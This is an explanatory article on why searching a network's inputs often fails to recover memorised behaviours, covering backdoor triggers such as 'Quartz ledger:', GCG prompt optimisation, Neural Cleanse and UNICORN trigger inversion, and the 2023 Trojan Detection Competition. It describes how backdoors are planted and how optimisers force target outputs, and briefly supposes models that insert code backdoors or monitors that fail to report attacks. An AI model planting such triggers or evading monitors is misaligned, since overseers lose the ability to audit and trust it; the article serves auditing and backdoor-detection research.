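# Why searching for inputs can fail to reveal what a neural network has memorised

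## What it means to search for the inputs a network has memorised

A neural network can learn to behave one way on a few inputs and another way on all others. Suppose a small network reads a string of 34 bits and returns a single number. Its developer picks 16 strings at random and trains the network so that its output means "yes" for those strings and "no" for all others. The developer then gives an auditor the network but not the list. The auditor can read every number inside the network and run it on any string, and must work out what the 16 strings are.

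There are about 17 billion strings of 34 bits, so with enough computing time the auditor could try them all. At 64 bits there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, which is too many to try. The auditor can instead search by starting from some string, seeing what the network returns, and repeatedly changing the string to bring the answer closer to "yes". This works on some networks and fails on others, and it can fail in two different ways. Whether this search works matters beyond bit strings because large language models can also have behaviour that appears only in response to a phrase or situation no tester has thought of.

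### Scores, gradients and triggers

The network is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, here 34 zeros and ones, and returns a score $f(x)$. A score above some threshold counts as "yes". The network computes the score through layers of multiplications and additions, with a simple nonlinear step after each layer. The coefficients in those layers are the weights, which an algorithm adjusted during training until the scores on the examples matched their labels. The auditor keeps the weights fixed and varies $x$. Any procedure that varies the input of a fixed network to raise a chosen score is an input-space search.

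The auditor can do better than trying changes blindly by computing the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which is the list of slopes $\partial f/\partial x_1, \dots, \partial f/\partial x_{34}$. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when one coordinate moves slightly and the others stay fixed. If bit 7 is currently 0 and its slope is 0.8, then changing it to 1 should raise the score by roughly 0.8. This estimate is rough because a bit can only flip between 0 and 1, and a slope that is accurate close to $x$ may be misleading over that whole distance. The auditor can therefore use the gradient to choose which changes to try, but has to run the network on the changed string to find out their effect.

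An auditor needs access to a network's internals to compute its gradients. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call access "black-box" if the auditor can only send queries and read outputs, and "white-box" if the auditor also has the weights, gradients and activations (the intermediate values that the layers compute). They also define "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer trained and deployed the system. The auditor of the bit-string network has white-box access but very little outside-the-box access.

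The 16 strings are the network's secrets, and its "yes" to them is a memorised behaviour, meaning an output that a network learned to give on a small set of specific inputs and on almost nothing else. An input, or part of one, that sets off the behaviour is a trigger. In language models the best-studied case is the backdoor, where someone plants a trigger during training. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trains a small model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user's suggestion. After training, the model answers Lima when a user guesses Quito, but agrees on Quito when the phrase comes before the same question. A working backdoor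 of this kind succeeds on nearly every triggered prompt, and Khilar's models still answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly.

A backdoor can be harmless. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a Latin phrase of nine tokens (the word fragments that language models read) during its original training. The phrase makes the model switch from English to French.

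"Quartz ledger:" is an intended trigger because the attacker used it in training. Other phrases may also work even though the attacker didn't train the model on them, and these are unintended triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored models also gave harmful responses to trigger words the attacker had not planted.

### Why ordinary testing misses the behaviour

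A tester who draws strings at random will almost never find a secret. If a share $p$ of all inputs triggers the behaviour, the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss it is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. For 16 secrets among the 34-bit strings, $p$ is a little under $10^{-9}$. A million random tests have less than one chance in a thousand of finding even one secret, so they would almost certainly give the same results as tests of a network that answers "no" to every input.

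Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when a behaviour is much rarer than one in $n$, a sample of $n$ nearly always contains no cases of it. The sample therefore cannot be used to distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. They study ways to estimate such probabilities without waiting for the behaviour to occur, a problem they call low probability estimation.

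Training does not remove the problem either, because it minimises the average error over examples, and errors on a tiny fraction of inputs barely affect that average. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes this point for language models and reports that plain sampling becomes infeasible at probabilities of about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$. In a system that receives a billion prompts a day, an output with probability $10^{-9}$ would still appear about once a day. Someone who has planted a trigger can also enter it deliberately.

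Language models also have far more possible inputs than a tester can try. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the phrase "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are nearly $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible phrases of that length, and the tester does not know how long the phrase is.

Language models sometimes reproduce text they saw in training, so sampling from a model might reveal the phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor tied to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model generated with no prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the behaviour. This is a single backdoor and a small sample, but it gives some idea of how rare the relevant inputs are.

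### The problem that "Eliciting bad contexts" poses

If waiting for the input is hopeless, the auditor has to construct it. *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025), a short forum post, presents this as a research problem. A language model behaves innocuously in some context A but would have behaved maliciously in a related context B, for instance by ignoring a security bug or inserting a backdoor into code. The task is to produce B, given A and the model. The post assumes that the model in some sense "knows" about B, meaning that an honest model would tell us about it.

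The task is appealing partly because it sounds modest: some string makes this particular model produce a bad result, and we only have to find it. Irving and colleagues also had uses in mind. Developers may set one model to monitor another for attacks, and a method for eliciting bad contexts could look for an input that makes the monitor fail to report one. In debate training, where two models argue before a judge, the debaters might systematically avoid a kind of counterargument that would change who wins. Developers could occasionally use extra compute to search for those arguments, then train the results into models that need less compute.

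Finding B presumably takes white-box methods, but confirming it takes only the model's outputs. An auditor can run the model on a candidate and recognise success, provided that someone has a reliable way to judge an output as bad. The post contrasts this with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can independently check the report. In that problem, even a correct answer may be impossible to recognise.

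A confirmed hit proves that a bad context exists, but an empty search doesn't by itself prove that there are none. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on how likely the search was to find a bad context if one existed. According to Irving and colleagues, none of the approaches they considered promising worked yet in early 2025.

Irving and his co-authors cautioned that constructing an entire bad context could be harder for a model than knowing that one exists. Similarly, a login program can recognise the right password from a stored fingerprint without being able to write the password out. They did not expect this difficulty to be most of the problem in practice, and argued that solving only the cases where it does not arise would already remove a lot of risk. That is a judgement about which cases are common, and the post gives no measurements to support it.

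The other caveat concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safety training. If a model is still open to jailbreaks, some context may always produce a bad output, even when the model is "not misbehaving" in any sense that matters to the auditor. The post describes "bad contexts that aren't jailbreaks" as still a sensible notion, though a subtle one to define, and readers argued over where to draw the line.

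In another objection, a commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts* doubted that models store a list of the situations in which they would behave badly, and expected them to reason their way to a decision case by case. If so, there may be no stored input to recover. Memorised bit strings represent the narrower case where training tied the output to particular inputs. That case should be easier, so if a method cannot recover 16 memorised strings, there is little reason to trust it on a model that schemes on the spot.

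### Goodhart's law and the two proxies

Running the network on a candidate string gives the auditor a score, but the auditor wants to know whether the developer trained on that string. As the jailbreak caveat suggests, the score is only a proxy for this, and proxies tend to become less reliable when a search optimises for them.

This weakness is called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later version that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more strictly, as occurring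 when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In its basic model, every state $s$ has a true value $G(s)$ and a measured value $M(s)$. The optimiser keeps only the states where $M(s)$ exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold.

Input search fits this model directly. The states are inputs, $M(x)$ is the output score, and $G(x)$ is 1 if the network learned $x$ in training and 0 if it did not. Every high score on the data the developer used may belong to a learned input, but a search also covers inputs outside that data. If only one phrase in a trillion sets off a backdoor by accident, the $6 \times 10^{18}$ four-token phrases in Khilar's example still include about six million unintended triggers, compared with one that the attacker planted. No ordinary test would detect such a low error rate, but a search for high scores selects for those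 errors.

How bad this gets depends on which inputs score highest. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, $M = G + \xi$, and ask what happens to the expected goal, $\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m]$, as the threshold $m$ rises. If goal and discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, and the goal varies more, each unit increase in the proxy raises the expected goal by a fixed amount, $\mathrm{Var}(G)/(\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi))$. The correlation between proxy and goal fades as the threshold rises, but the expected goal keeps growing, a case they call benign. If extreme values are far more common in the discrepancy than in the goal, the top scores come from the discrepancy, and in their worked example of this kind the expected goal falls to its minimum. In input search, the benign outcome requires the learned inputs to score highest, because if gibberish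 can score higher, a more powerful search returns more of it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a related setting, searching over a language model's answers instead of its inputs. A small scoring model served as the proxy, and a larger "gold" scoring model stood in for human judgement. They generated $n$ answers, kept the one the proxy scored highest, and recorded its gold score. The gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the distance that this selection moves the answers from the model's ordinary ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. It rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. They chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

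To reach a high score, a search relies on a second proxy, treating each local rise in the score as a sign that a learned input is near. A rise is not guaranteed to mean this. Imagine two networks that have both memorised the same 34-bit secret. Network A returns the number of positions in which the input matches the secret. Network B returns 1 for the secret and 0 for every other string. Both answer "yes" only to the secret, and in both the secret alone gets the top score, so the first proxy is perfect. From a random start in A, an auditor can flip each bit in turn, keep the flips that raise the score, and find the secret within 34 trials. In B, every trial returns 0 until the auditor guesses the whole secret. Trained networks fall somewhere between A and B, and a developer can unintentionally push one towards B by including "no" examples that differ from a secret in only a few places.

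Only the first breakdown is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. The score tracked the goal on ordinary inputs, but optimising the score broke that relationship. An auditor can respond by searching less hard or by restricting the search to plausible inputs. In network B, the score had no relationship to the goal to begin with, so it cannot guide even a gentler search. This failure is Goodhart-like in a looser sense, since the auditor trusted a regularity that held in other networks but does not hold in this one. It would become a strict case if a developer flattened the score on purpose, knowing that auditors search by maximising it. That would be close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart, where another party acts on the proxy because it knows how the optimiser will use it.

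When the first proxy fails, the search returns strings that meet its criterion, but the auditor doesn't know whether the network was trained on them. When the second fails, the search returns nothing, as it would for a network that had memorised nothing. To tell a failed search from a network with nothing memorised, the auditor needs to know how well the same search finds secrets that someone has deliberately planted in other networks.

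## How input search works, step by step

Input-space searches differ mainly in how they propose changes to the input and how many of those changes they test. The amount of computation a search needs depends mostly on how many times the auditor has to run the network.

### Hill-climbing on an easy score

The easiest case is a network like A, whose score is the number of positions where the input matches its one secret. If the secret has 28 bits, a random starting string is wrong in about 14 positions, because each bit has an even chance of being wrong.

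In hill-climbing, the auditor flips each of the 28 bits separately, runs the network on the 28 resulting strings, and keeps the flip that gives the highest score. Each round corrects one wrong bit, so the search needs about 14 rounds of 28 evaluations, or 392 in all. Trying all $2^{28}$ possible strings, about 268 million, would take up to 685,000 times as many evaluations.

If the auditor keeps every improvement as soon as it turns up, the search takes even fewer evaluations. It takes 28 here because each bit adds to the score independently of the others. In a trained network, the effect of one bit usually depends on the rest of the string, so a flip that raised the score early on may lower it later. The auditor then has to keep going back over the positions until a full pass brings no improvement.

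All of this assumes that, from every string except the secret, at least one single flip raises the score. If the score rises towards the secret only within three flips of it and is flat everywhere else, hill-climbing can't tell which bit to flip until a random start lands in that region. For a 28-bit secret, the region holds 3,683 strings, or about one in 73,000, so the auditor can keep drawing random strings until one lands there. For a 64-bit secret with a region of the same radius, this would take around $4 \times 10^{14}$ draws.

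Hill-climbing can also stop at a local optimum, a string that isn't the secret but that no single flip improves. For example, suppose the network's score is the number of matching bits, plus 2 points whenever bits 3 and 9 are equal. The secret has a 1 in both places and the current string has a 0 in both. Correcting only one of them gains a point but loses the 2-point bonus, so the search rejects it. Correcting both together would gain 2 points and keep the bonus.

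When single flips stop helping, the usual remedy is to try changing two positions at once. A 28-bit string has 378 pairs of positions, a 34-bit string has 561 and a 64-bit string has 2,016, so testing every pair is practical on a small network. Testing changes to three or more positions quickly takes much more computation, since a 64-bit string has 41,664 triples. Even then, changing three positions may not be enough when changing two has failed.

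The auditor also needs to start from many random strings, because some runs get stuck and each run ends at only one string. With 16 secrets, later runs will often end at a secret already found. If every run ended at a secret and each secret were equally likely, finding all 16 would take about 54 runs on average. In practice, some secrets may be much easier to reach than others, in which case the last few take more runs to find.

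Hill-climbing needs only the network's scores, so it works with black-box access that exposes them. It returns a list of strings ranked by score.

### Gradient ascent, then rounding

With white-box access, the auditor can learn about all positions at once. In the easy example, let $s_i$ be bit $i$ of the secret and extend the score to inputs between 0 and 1 by writing it as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{28} \left[ s_i x_i + (1 - s_i)(1 - x_i) \right].$$

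The slope at position $i$ is $2s_i - 1$, which is $+1$ if the secret has a 1 there and $-1$ if it has a 0. A single gradient therefore gives the whole secret, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Real networks bend, so their slopes change as the input moves and the auditor has to take many small steps. Gradient ascent starts from a list of random numbers instead of a string of bits, and repeatedly applies

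$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla f(x),$$

where $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is a small step size. When the score stops rising, the auditor rounds each number to the nearest valid value. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass however long the input is, whereas a round of hill-climbing needs one forward pass for every position. On images, where almost any list of pixel values is a valid input, rounding hardly matters, and researchers use the same ascent to make pictures of what parts of a network respond to.

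Rounding is the weakest step when the inputs are bits. A network trained only on zeros and ones was not trained to score values like 0.6, so the score may peak between valid strings, and the nearest valid string may score no better than a random one. The rounded string can still be a useful starting point for a hill-climbing search.

Input search is harder with language models because text is made of discrete tokens, not numbers that can be adjusted slightly and then rounded. The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Gradient ascent can change an embedding freely, but the result generally matches no token, and replacing it with the nearest real one can undo the gain. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared methods for making a language model produce an exact target text. PEZ and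 GBDA, which work through continuous versions of the prompt, never succeeded. AutoPrompt, an older method that swaps whole tokens, succeeded 25% of the time, and the paper's own method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), succeeded 88% of the time.

### GCG: estimate, shortlist, test

Zou and colleagues developed GCG to attack safety training, but auditors can use it too, because it searches for a prompt that makes a chosen output likely. It takes the model's weights, a starting prompt $x$, the positions it may change, and a target output. It tries to lower the loss $L(x) = -\log p(\text{target} \mid x)$, which is small when the model is likely to produce the target after the prompt.

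Ideally, each round would test every replacement for every token and make the best one. For a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the size in Khilar's main model, and 20 positions, that would be 983,040 runs per round. GCG uses the gradient to avoid most of them:

1. It represents the token at each position as a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, which is 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others. It then computes the slope of the loss with respect to every entry. If $g_u$ is the slope for the current token $u$ and $g_v$ is the slope for another token $v$, swapping $u$ for $v$ should change the loss by about $g_v - g_u$.
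2. At each position, it puts the $k$ tokens with the lowest slopes on a shortlist, since these are the swaps with the largest predicted falls in the loss.
3. It draws $B$ swaps at random from the shortlists and runs the model on each changed prompt to get the actual loss.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest actual loss and returns to the first step.

With $k = 256$ and $B = 512$, each round takes one gradient computation and 512 runs of the model. The gradient gives only a straight-line estimate of the effect of each of the 983,040 swaps, so the third step runs the model to catch wrong predictions. Those runs account for most of the computation.

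AutoPrompt uses the same kind of gradient estimate as GCG, but it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads its tests over all positions. Zou and colleagues called this a seemingly minor change, but found that it made a large difference even when both methods tested the same number of swaps per round. GCG, as they wrote it, also makes the best tested swap even if the result is worse than the current prompt, so it can leave some local optima that would stop an ordinary hill-climb.

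GCG is much less useful on bit strings. Each bit has only one alternative, so a 34-bit string has 34 possible single flips, and the auditor can test all of them exactly. GCG's estimates help a lot more when there are a million options to narrow to a few hundred.

Gradients can be less important in language models too. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GCG to audit models for text memorised from their training data. They then repeated the audit with a random search, which draws replacements from the whole vocabulary and keeps the best of each batch, and found similar trends. Random search needs the probability the model gives to the target text but no gradients.

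Their audit starts with a known text and searches for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. The number of tokens in the text is then divided by the number in that prompt, and the text counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. This differs from memorisation in the sense of a behaviour tied to specific inputs, because the prompt that GCG finds need not have appeared in training.

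The search begins with five random tokens and runs up to 200 rounds of GCG. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer. If it fails, it tries again with five more tokens and a higher limit on rounds. By this measure, Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, had memorised 47% of a set of famous quotes but only 11% of paraphrases of them. Because GCG can miss the shortest prompt, the true compression ratio may be higher than the reported one, so a weak search makes a text look less memorised than it is. For a small model on one modest graphics card, the search took a few minutes for an easily compressed text and around 10 hours in the worst case. Models with 7 billion parameters or more needed four such cards.

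### Which score to climb

Searches tend to score a prompt by the probability of a particular output, because a yes-or-no score for misbehaviour gives them very little to follow. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) point out in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that a change to the prompt may bring the model closer to the behaviour without altering the text it generates. The probability of an output can rise well before the output appears. Judging a behaviour also usually takes many tokens of output, and the auditor can't take gradients through the choice of each token.

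They also use the logarithm of the probability for a practical reason. A network computes a raw number and then converts it to a probability. If the probability of "yes" is $2 \times 10^{-9}$, its slope with respect to the raw number is also about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, while the slope of the log-probability is almost exactly 1. Using the logarithm therefore stops the final conversion from hiding a signal, although it can't create one where the raw number itself doesn't change with the input.

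For a target of several tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the log-likelihood adds up the terms for the individual tokens:

$$\log p(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

This sum counts an improvement in any token's log-probability equally. But if the model always outputs its most likely next token, a single target token that isn't the most likely makes the output differ from the target. For example, prompt A might give the four tokens of a target the probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2, while prompt B gives each of them 0.6. A has the higher log-likelihood, because the product of its probabilities is 0.19 and B's is 0.13. But B is certain to produce the target, since no other token can be more likely than one with a probability of 0.6, whereas with A another token may well be more likely than the last one.

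Straznickas and colleagues therefore concentrated on the least likely token. Let $\ell_i = -\log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$ be the loss for token $i$. Minimising the largest $\ell_i$ would do this, but it ignores all the other tokens and its gradient jumps whenever a different token becomes the worst. They used a smoother function called mellowmax, which Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed for choosing between actions:

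$$\mathrm{mm}_\omega(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n) = \frac{1}{\omega} \log\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega \ell_i} \right).$$

The constant $\omega$ controls how much the function concentrates on the worst token. As $\omega$ approaches 0, the result approaches the ordinary average, which ranks prompts exactly as the log-likelihood does. As $\omega$ grows, the result approaches the maximum. Asadi and Littman also derive the function's slope with respect to each entry, which here is $e^{\omega \ell_i} / \sum_j e^{\omega \ell_j}$. These slopes add up to 1, so each one is the share of weight the search gives to that token.

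With $\omega = 1$, each $e^{\ell_i}$ is one divided by the token's probability. Prompt A's last token then gets 62% of the weight, compared with 25% in the ordinary average. The mellowmax loss is 0.70 for A and 0.51 for B, so the search now ranks B, the prompt that works, above A.

Straznickas and colleagues report that this score improved GCG dramatically, but give no separate figure for it. Tuning GCG's settings cut their average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 on one high-end graphics card. An auditor who stopped after 20 seconds would often find an input with the tuned version but not with the default one, which is a reason to be careful with failed searches. The researchers also complain that papers comparing new methods with GCG often gave it poor settings or counted the computation unfairly. Token optimisers from 2025 and 2026 outperform GCG, so its failure on a model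 is weaker evidence that no such input exists than it was in 2023.

Better optimisation doesn't change what the score measures. In the competition, GCG found inputs that produced every planted output, but it didn't identify the intended triggers. The auditor also has to specify the output in advance to compute the log-likelihood score. An auditor who only suspects that a language model does something bad would have to guess possible outputs and search for inputs that produce each one.

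### Trigger inversion for images

Input search is easier with an image classifier because the auditor can run a separate search for every label on its fixed list of outputs. The aim is to reconstruct a backdoor trigger, such as a small white square that makes the classifier read any digit as a 4. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced a widely copied method that needs the network and a set of correctly labelled clean images, but no example of the trigger.

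Their method looks for one change that works on all the images. It describes the change with a pattern $\Delta$, which is an image of the same size as the input, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered image is

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot \Delta,$$

where the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a suspected target label $y_t$, the search then solves

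$$\min_{m, \Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda |m|.$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean images, $f$ is the classifier, and $\ell$ is the classification loss, which is small when the classifier assigns the altered image to $y_t$. The term $|m|$ is the sum of the values in the mask, so it measures how much of the image the change covers. Without that penalty, the search could paste a complete picture of a 4 over every image, which would fool any classifier and reveal nothing. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and the method adjusts it during the search so that the classifier still assigns more than 99% of the altered images to $y_t$. Because the mask and pattern can take intermediate values, the whole search can use ordinary gradient descent.

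The search finds a change to the image for every label, so the auditor must compare the sizes of these changes to tell a backdoor from a label that is merely easy to confuse with others. A backdoor works from any starting image, so the smallest change that leads to its target label can be no bigger than the backdoor's trigger. For other labels, the change has to cover much more of the image. The method takes the median size over all labels, measures how far each label's size is from that median relative to the typical spread, and flags any label whose change is unusually small.

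Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored classifiers and their clean versions. It correctly separated the two groups, but in two of the backdoored models it also flagged labels that the backdoor didn't target, including 23 in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels. Searching that model took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics card. The researchers cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only those for the most suspicious labels and a random sample for comparison.

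The reconstructed triggers resembled the originals in the simpler cases. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the attacker's trigger covered 16 pixels, and the reconstruction had a size of 12 and appeared in the same corner. For one of the face recognisers, the trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstruction had a size of 311 and appeared in a different place, but it still set off the backdoor. The penalty on size partly explains the difference, because it removes any part of the trigger that the network doesn't need.

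The formula for $A$ also limits the search to triggers that replace the same pixels in every image. An attacker could use a colour filter or a slight warping of the whole picture, and no small patch describes either of these. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, therefore search for a transformation $\phi$ as well as a mask and a pattern $t$:

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1 - m) \cdot \phi(x) + m \cdot t\big).$$

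The transformation $\phi$ converts the image into another representation, the mask and pattern alter that representation, and the inverse $\phi^{-1}$ converts the result back into pixels. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this reduces to the Neural Cleanse formula. UNICORN uses one neural network as $\phi$ and another as its inverse, and trains both during the search.

With this freedom, a flexible enough transformation could turn any image into something that resembles the target label, even if the network has no backdoor, so UNICORN adds constraints. The second network must approximately undo the first, the mask may cover only about 10% of the transformed image, and the final picture must look similar to the original. The part of the network's internal activity that the trigger affects must also produce the target label whatever the rest of the image contains, as it would with a real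 backdoor. In one set of models, removing this last constraint reduced the share of images on which the reconstructed trigger worked from 94% to 65% on average.

The table compares the methods on models that classify small photographs. "Works" is the share of test images on which the reconstructed trigger produced the target label. "Detects" is the share of 40 models, half of them clean, that each method classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

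| Intended trigger | Neural Cleanse works | UNICORN works | Neural Cleanse detects | UNICORN detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | 92% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Photo filter | 64% | 97% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Warping | 62% | 100% | 67.5% | 92.5% |

Neural Cleanse does well when its assumptions about the trigger's form are correct, but its performance is close to guessing when the trigger is a filter. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse, and its broader formula still covers only a particular family of triggers. The "works" columns measure only whether a reconstructed trigger produces the label, so a method can score highly even if it has found an unintended trigger.

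Both methods also assume that the same change works on many different inputs. Zhu, Ning and colleagues describe backdoors that instead target one or a few specific images, and argue that trigger inversion fails to detect them because there is no trigger pattern to reconstruct. The network with 16 secret strings has no such pattern either. No change to an arbitrary string makes it a secret, short of replacing the whole string, so the auditor has to find each complete string using only the score as a guide.

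## Inputs that produce the behaviour but were never learned

Many different inputs can lead a language model to the same output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens but only about $2 \times 10^{56}$ outputs of 12 tokens. If the model always picks its most likely next token, each prompt leads to exactly one 12-token output, so the average output has about $4 \times 10^{37}$ prompts leading to it. The real distribution is very uneven, since most prompts lead to ordinary text and some outputs may have no 20-token prompt that produces them. But when a developer trains a model to give an odd output after ten particular sentences, a vast number of other prompts may produce it too, so a search for a high-scoring prompt won't necessarily find one of the ten.

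### The 2023 Trojan Detection Competition

A 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested this directly. The organisers planted backdoors, also called trojans, in two open language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model had 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. For example, the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" made the model produce a command that tampers with a Linux system.

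Entrants knew far more than an auditor normally would. The organisers gave them all 100 outputs, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights before and after the planting. Entrants had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 outputs. Straznickas and colleagues, who entered as the Confirm Labs team, won the track for the smaller model and came second on the larger one.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain how the organisers scored the entries. One score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), compares the text the model generates from a submitted trigger with the target output. The other, recall, compares the submitted triggers with the intended ones. For an output with $n$ intended triggers $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it is the average, over those triggers, of the closest match among the submitted triggers $s$:

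$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{s} \, \text{BLEU}(s, t_j).$$

BLEU is a standard measure of text similarity. It counts how many of the words and short runs of words in $s$ also occur in $t_j$, lowers the score if $s$ is too short, and equals 1 when the texts are identical. An entrant could therefore get a recall of 17% without finding any of the triggers, by submitting sentences that share some common words with them.

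The table shows Maloyan and colleagues' results for the smaller model. UAT is an older method that starts from a repeated dummy word and swaps tokens using gradient estimates. ARCA is a related search that can adjust the prompt and the output together.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| GBDA | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| UAT | 13.1% | 3.0% |
| ARCA | 7.7% | 35.8% |
| GCG, published code | 10.9% | 6.8% |
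| GCG, winning team | 16.7% | 98.7% |

The Confirm Labs team used GCG with the mellowmax score and carefully tuned settings, and its triggers produced every target output on its own machines. Its official scores were slightly lower, at 97% and 98%, because rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic made a few triggers fail when the organisers ran them in batches of a different size. No entrant exceeded 17% recall. Random guesses would have scored about 14–16% according to Straznickas and colleagues, and 14–17% according to Maloyan and colleagues, who guessed sentences resembling the triggers the organisers had revealed. The two accounts agree but are not independent, since Maloyan and colleagues cite the Confirm Labs write-up.

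The winning version of GCG scored 92 percentage points higher than the published version on REASR but only 6 points higher on recall, which brought recall just to the top of the range for random guessing. Better optimisation almost completely solved the problem of producing the outputs but gave the entrants almost no information about the training inputs.

### Starting the search at the right answer

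A search might miss the intended triggers just because there are so many possible inputs. Straznickas and colleagues ruled this out as the full explanation by starting GCG at the intended triggers. If training had tied an output tightly to a trigger, that trigger should be a local optimum, and the search should stay there.

In the smaller model from the competition's development phase, GCG stayed at only 5.5% of the intended triggers tested. In the corresponding model from the test phase, which the organisers had trained further to resist this kind of search, it stayed at about 33%. From the rest, it moved to a different input that gave the output a higher probability. Fifty rounds of GCG cut the loss by about 70% in the development model and about 30% in the test model. If a trigger initially gave its output a probability of 0.5, these cuts would raise it to 0.81 and 0.62 respectively.

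Even if an auditor guessed a trigger exactly and started the search from it, the search would return a different input for two-thirds of the triggers in the test model. Running it for longer wouldn't help. The intended triggers score far above ordinary text, but other inputs score higher still, which is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. Even if every intended trigger were a local optimum, a search from a random start could still settle on one of the many other inputs that produce the behaviour.

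Straznickas and colleagues tried several changes to the score to make it favour intended triggers, but none worked. Maloyan and colleagues also report that none of the objectives they explored isolated the intended triggers, even though they knew some of those triggers and could check their results against them.

The Confirm Labs team also found that the planted triggers were connected in some way. When they searched for a trigger for one output, starting from the known trigger for an unrelated output was much faster than starting from random tokens or ordinary text. Sometimes GCG needed only one to three rounds. It replaces one token per round, so in those cases the input it found differed from the known trigger by at most three tokens but produced the other output. An auditor who didn't know the training data could easily mistake such an input for a planted trigger. The team suspected that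 fine-tuning had created some shared structure between the triggers, and said they would start there if they tried again.

### Recovery since 2023

Nobody appears to have done better on the competition's own task. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports essentially the same figures for the smaller model, a recall of about 0.17 against a baseline of 0.14. He hypothesises that the gap between producing outputs and recovering triggers grows with model size. Khilar still cites the competition's recall of about 0.16 as the state of gradient-based recovery, before turning to a method that reads the weights directly.

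Researchers have made progress on an easier version of the problem, in which the trigger is a word or short phrase that works across many inputs. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) ranks candidate tokens for models with the planted trigger "Tell me seriously". "Seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens for every poisoned model, but first for none. Words ranked near it included "honest", "relief", "thankfully", "blast" and the Romanian for "healthy". An auditor with this list would have a good lead, but couldn't tell from the ranking alone which word the attacker had used.

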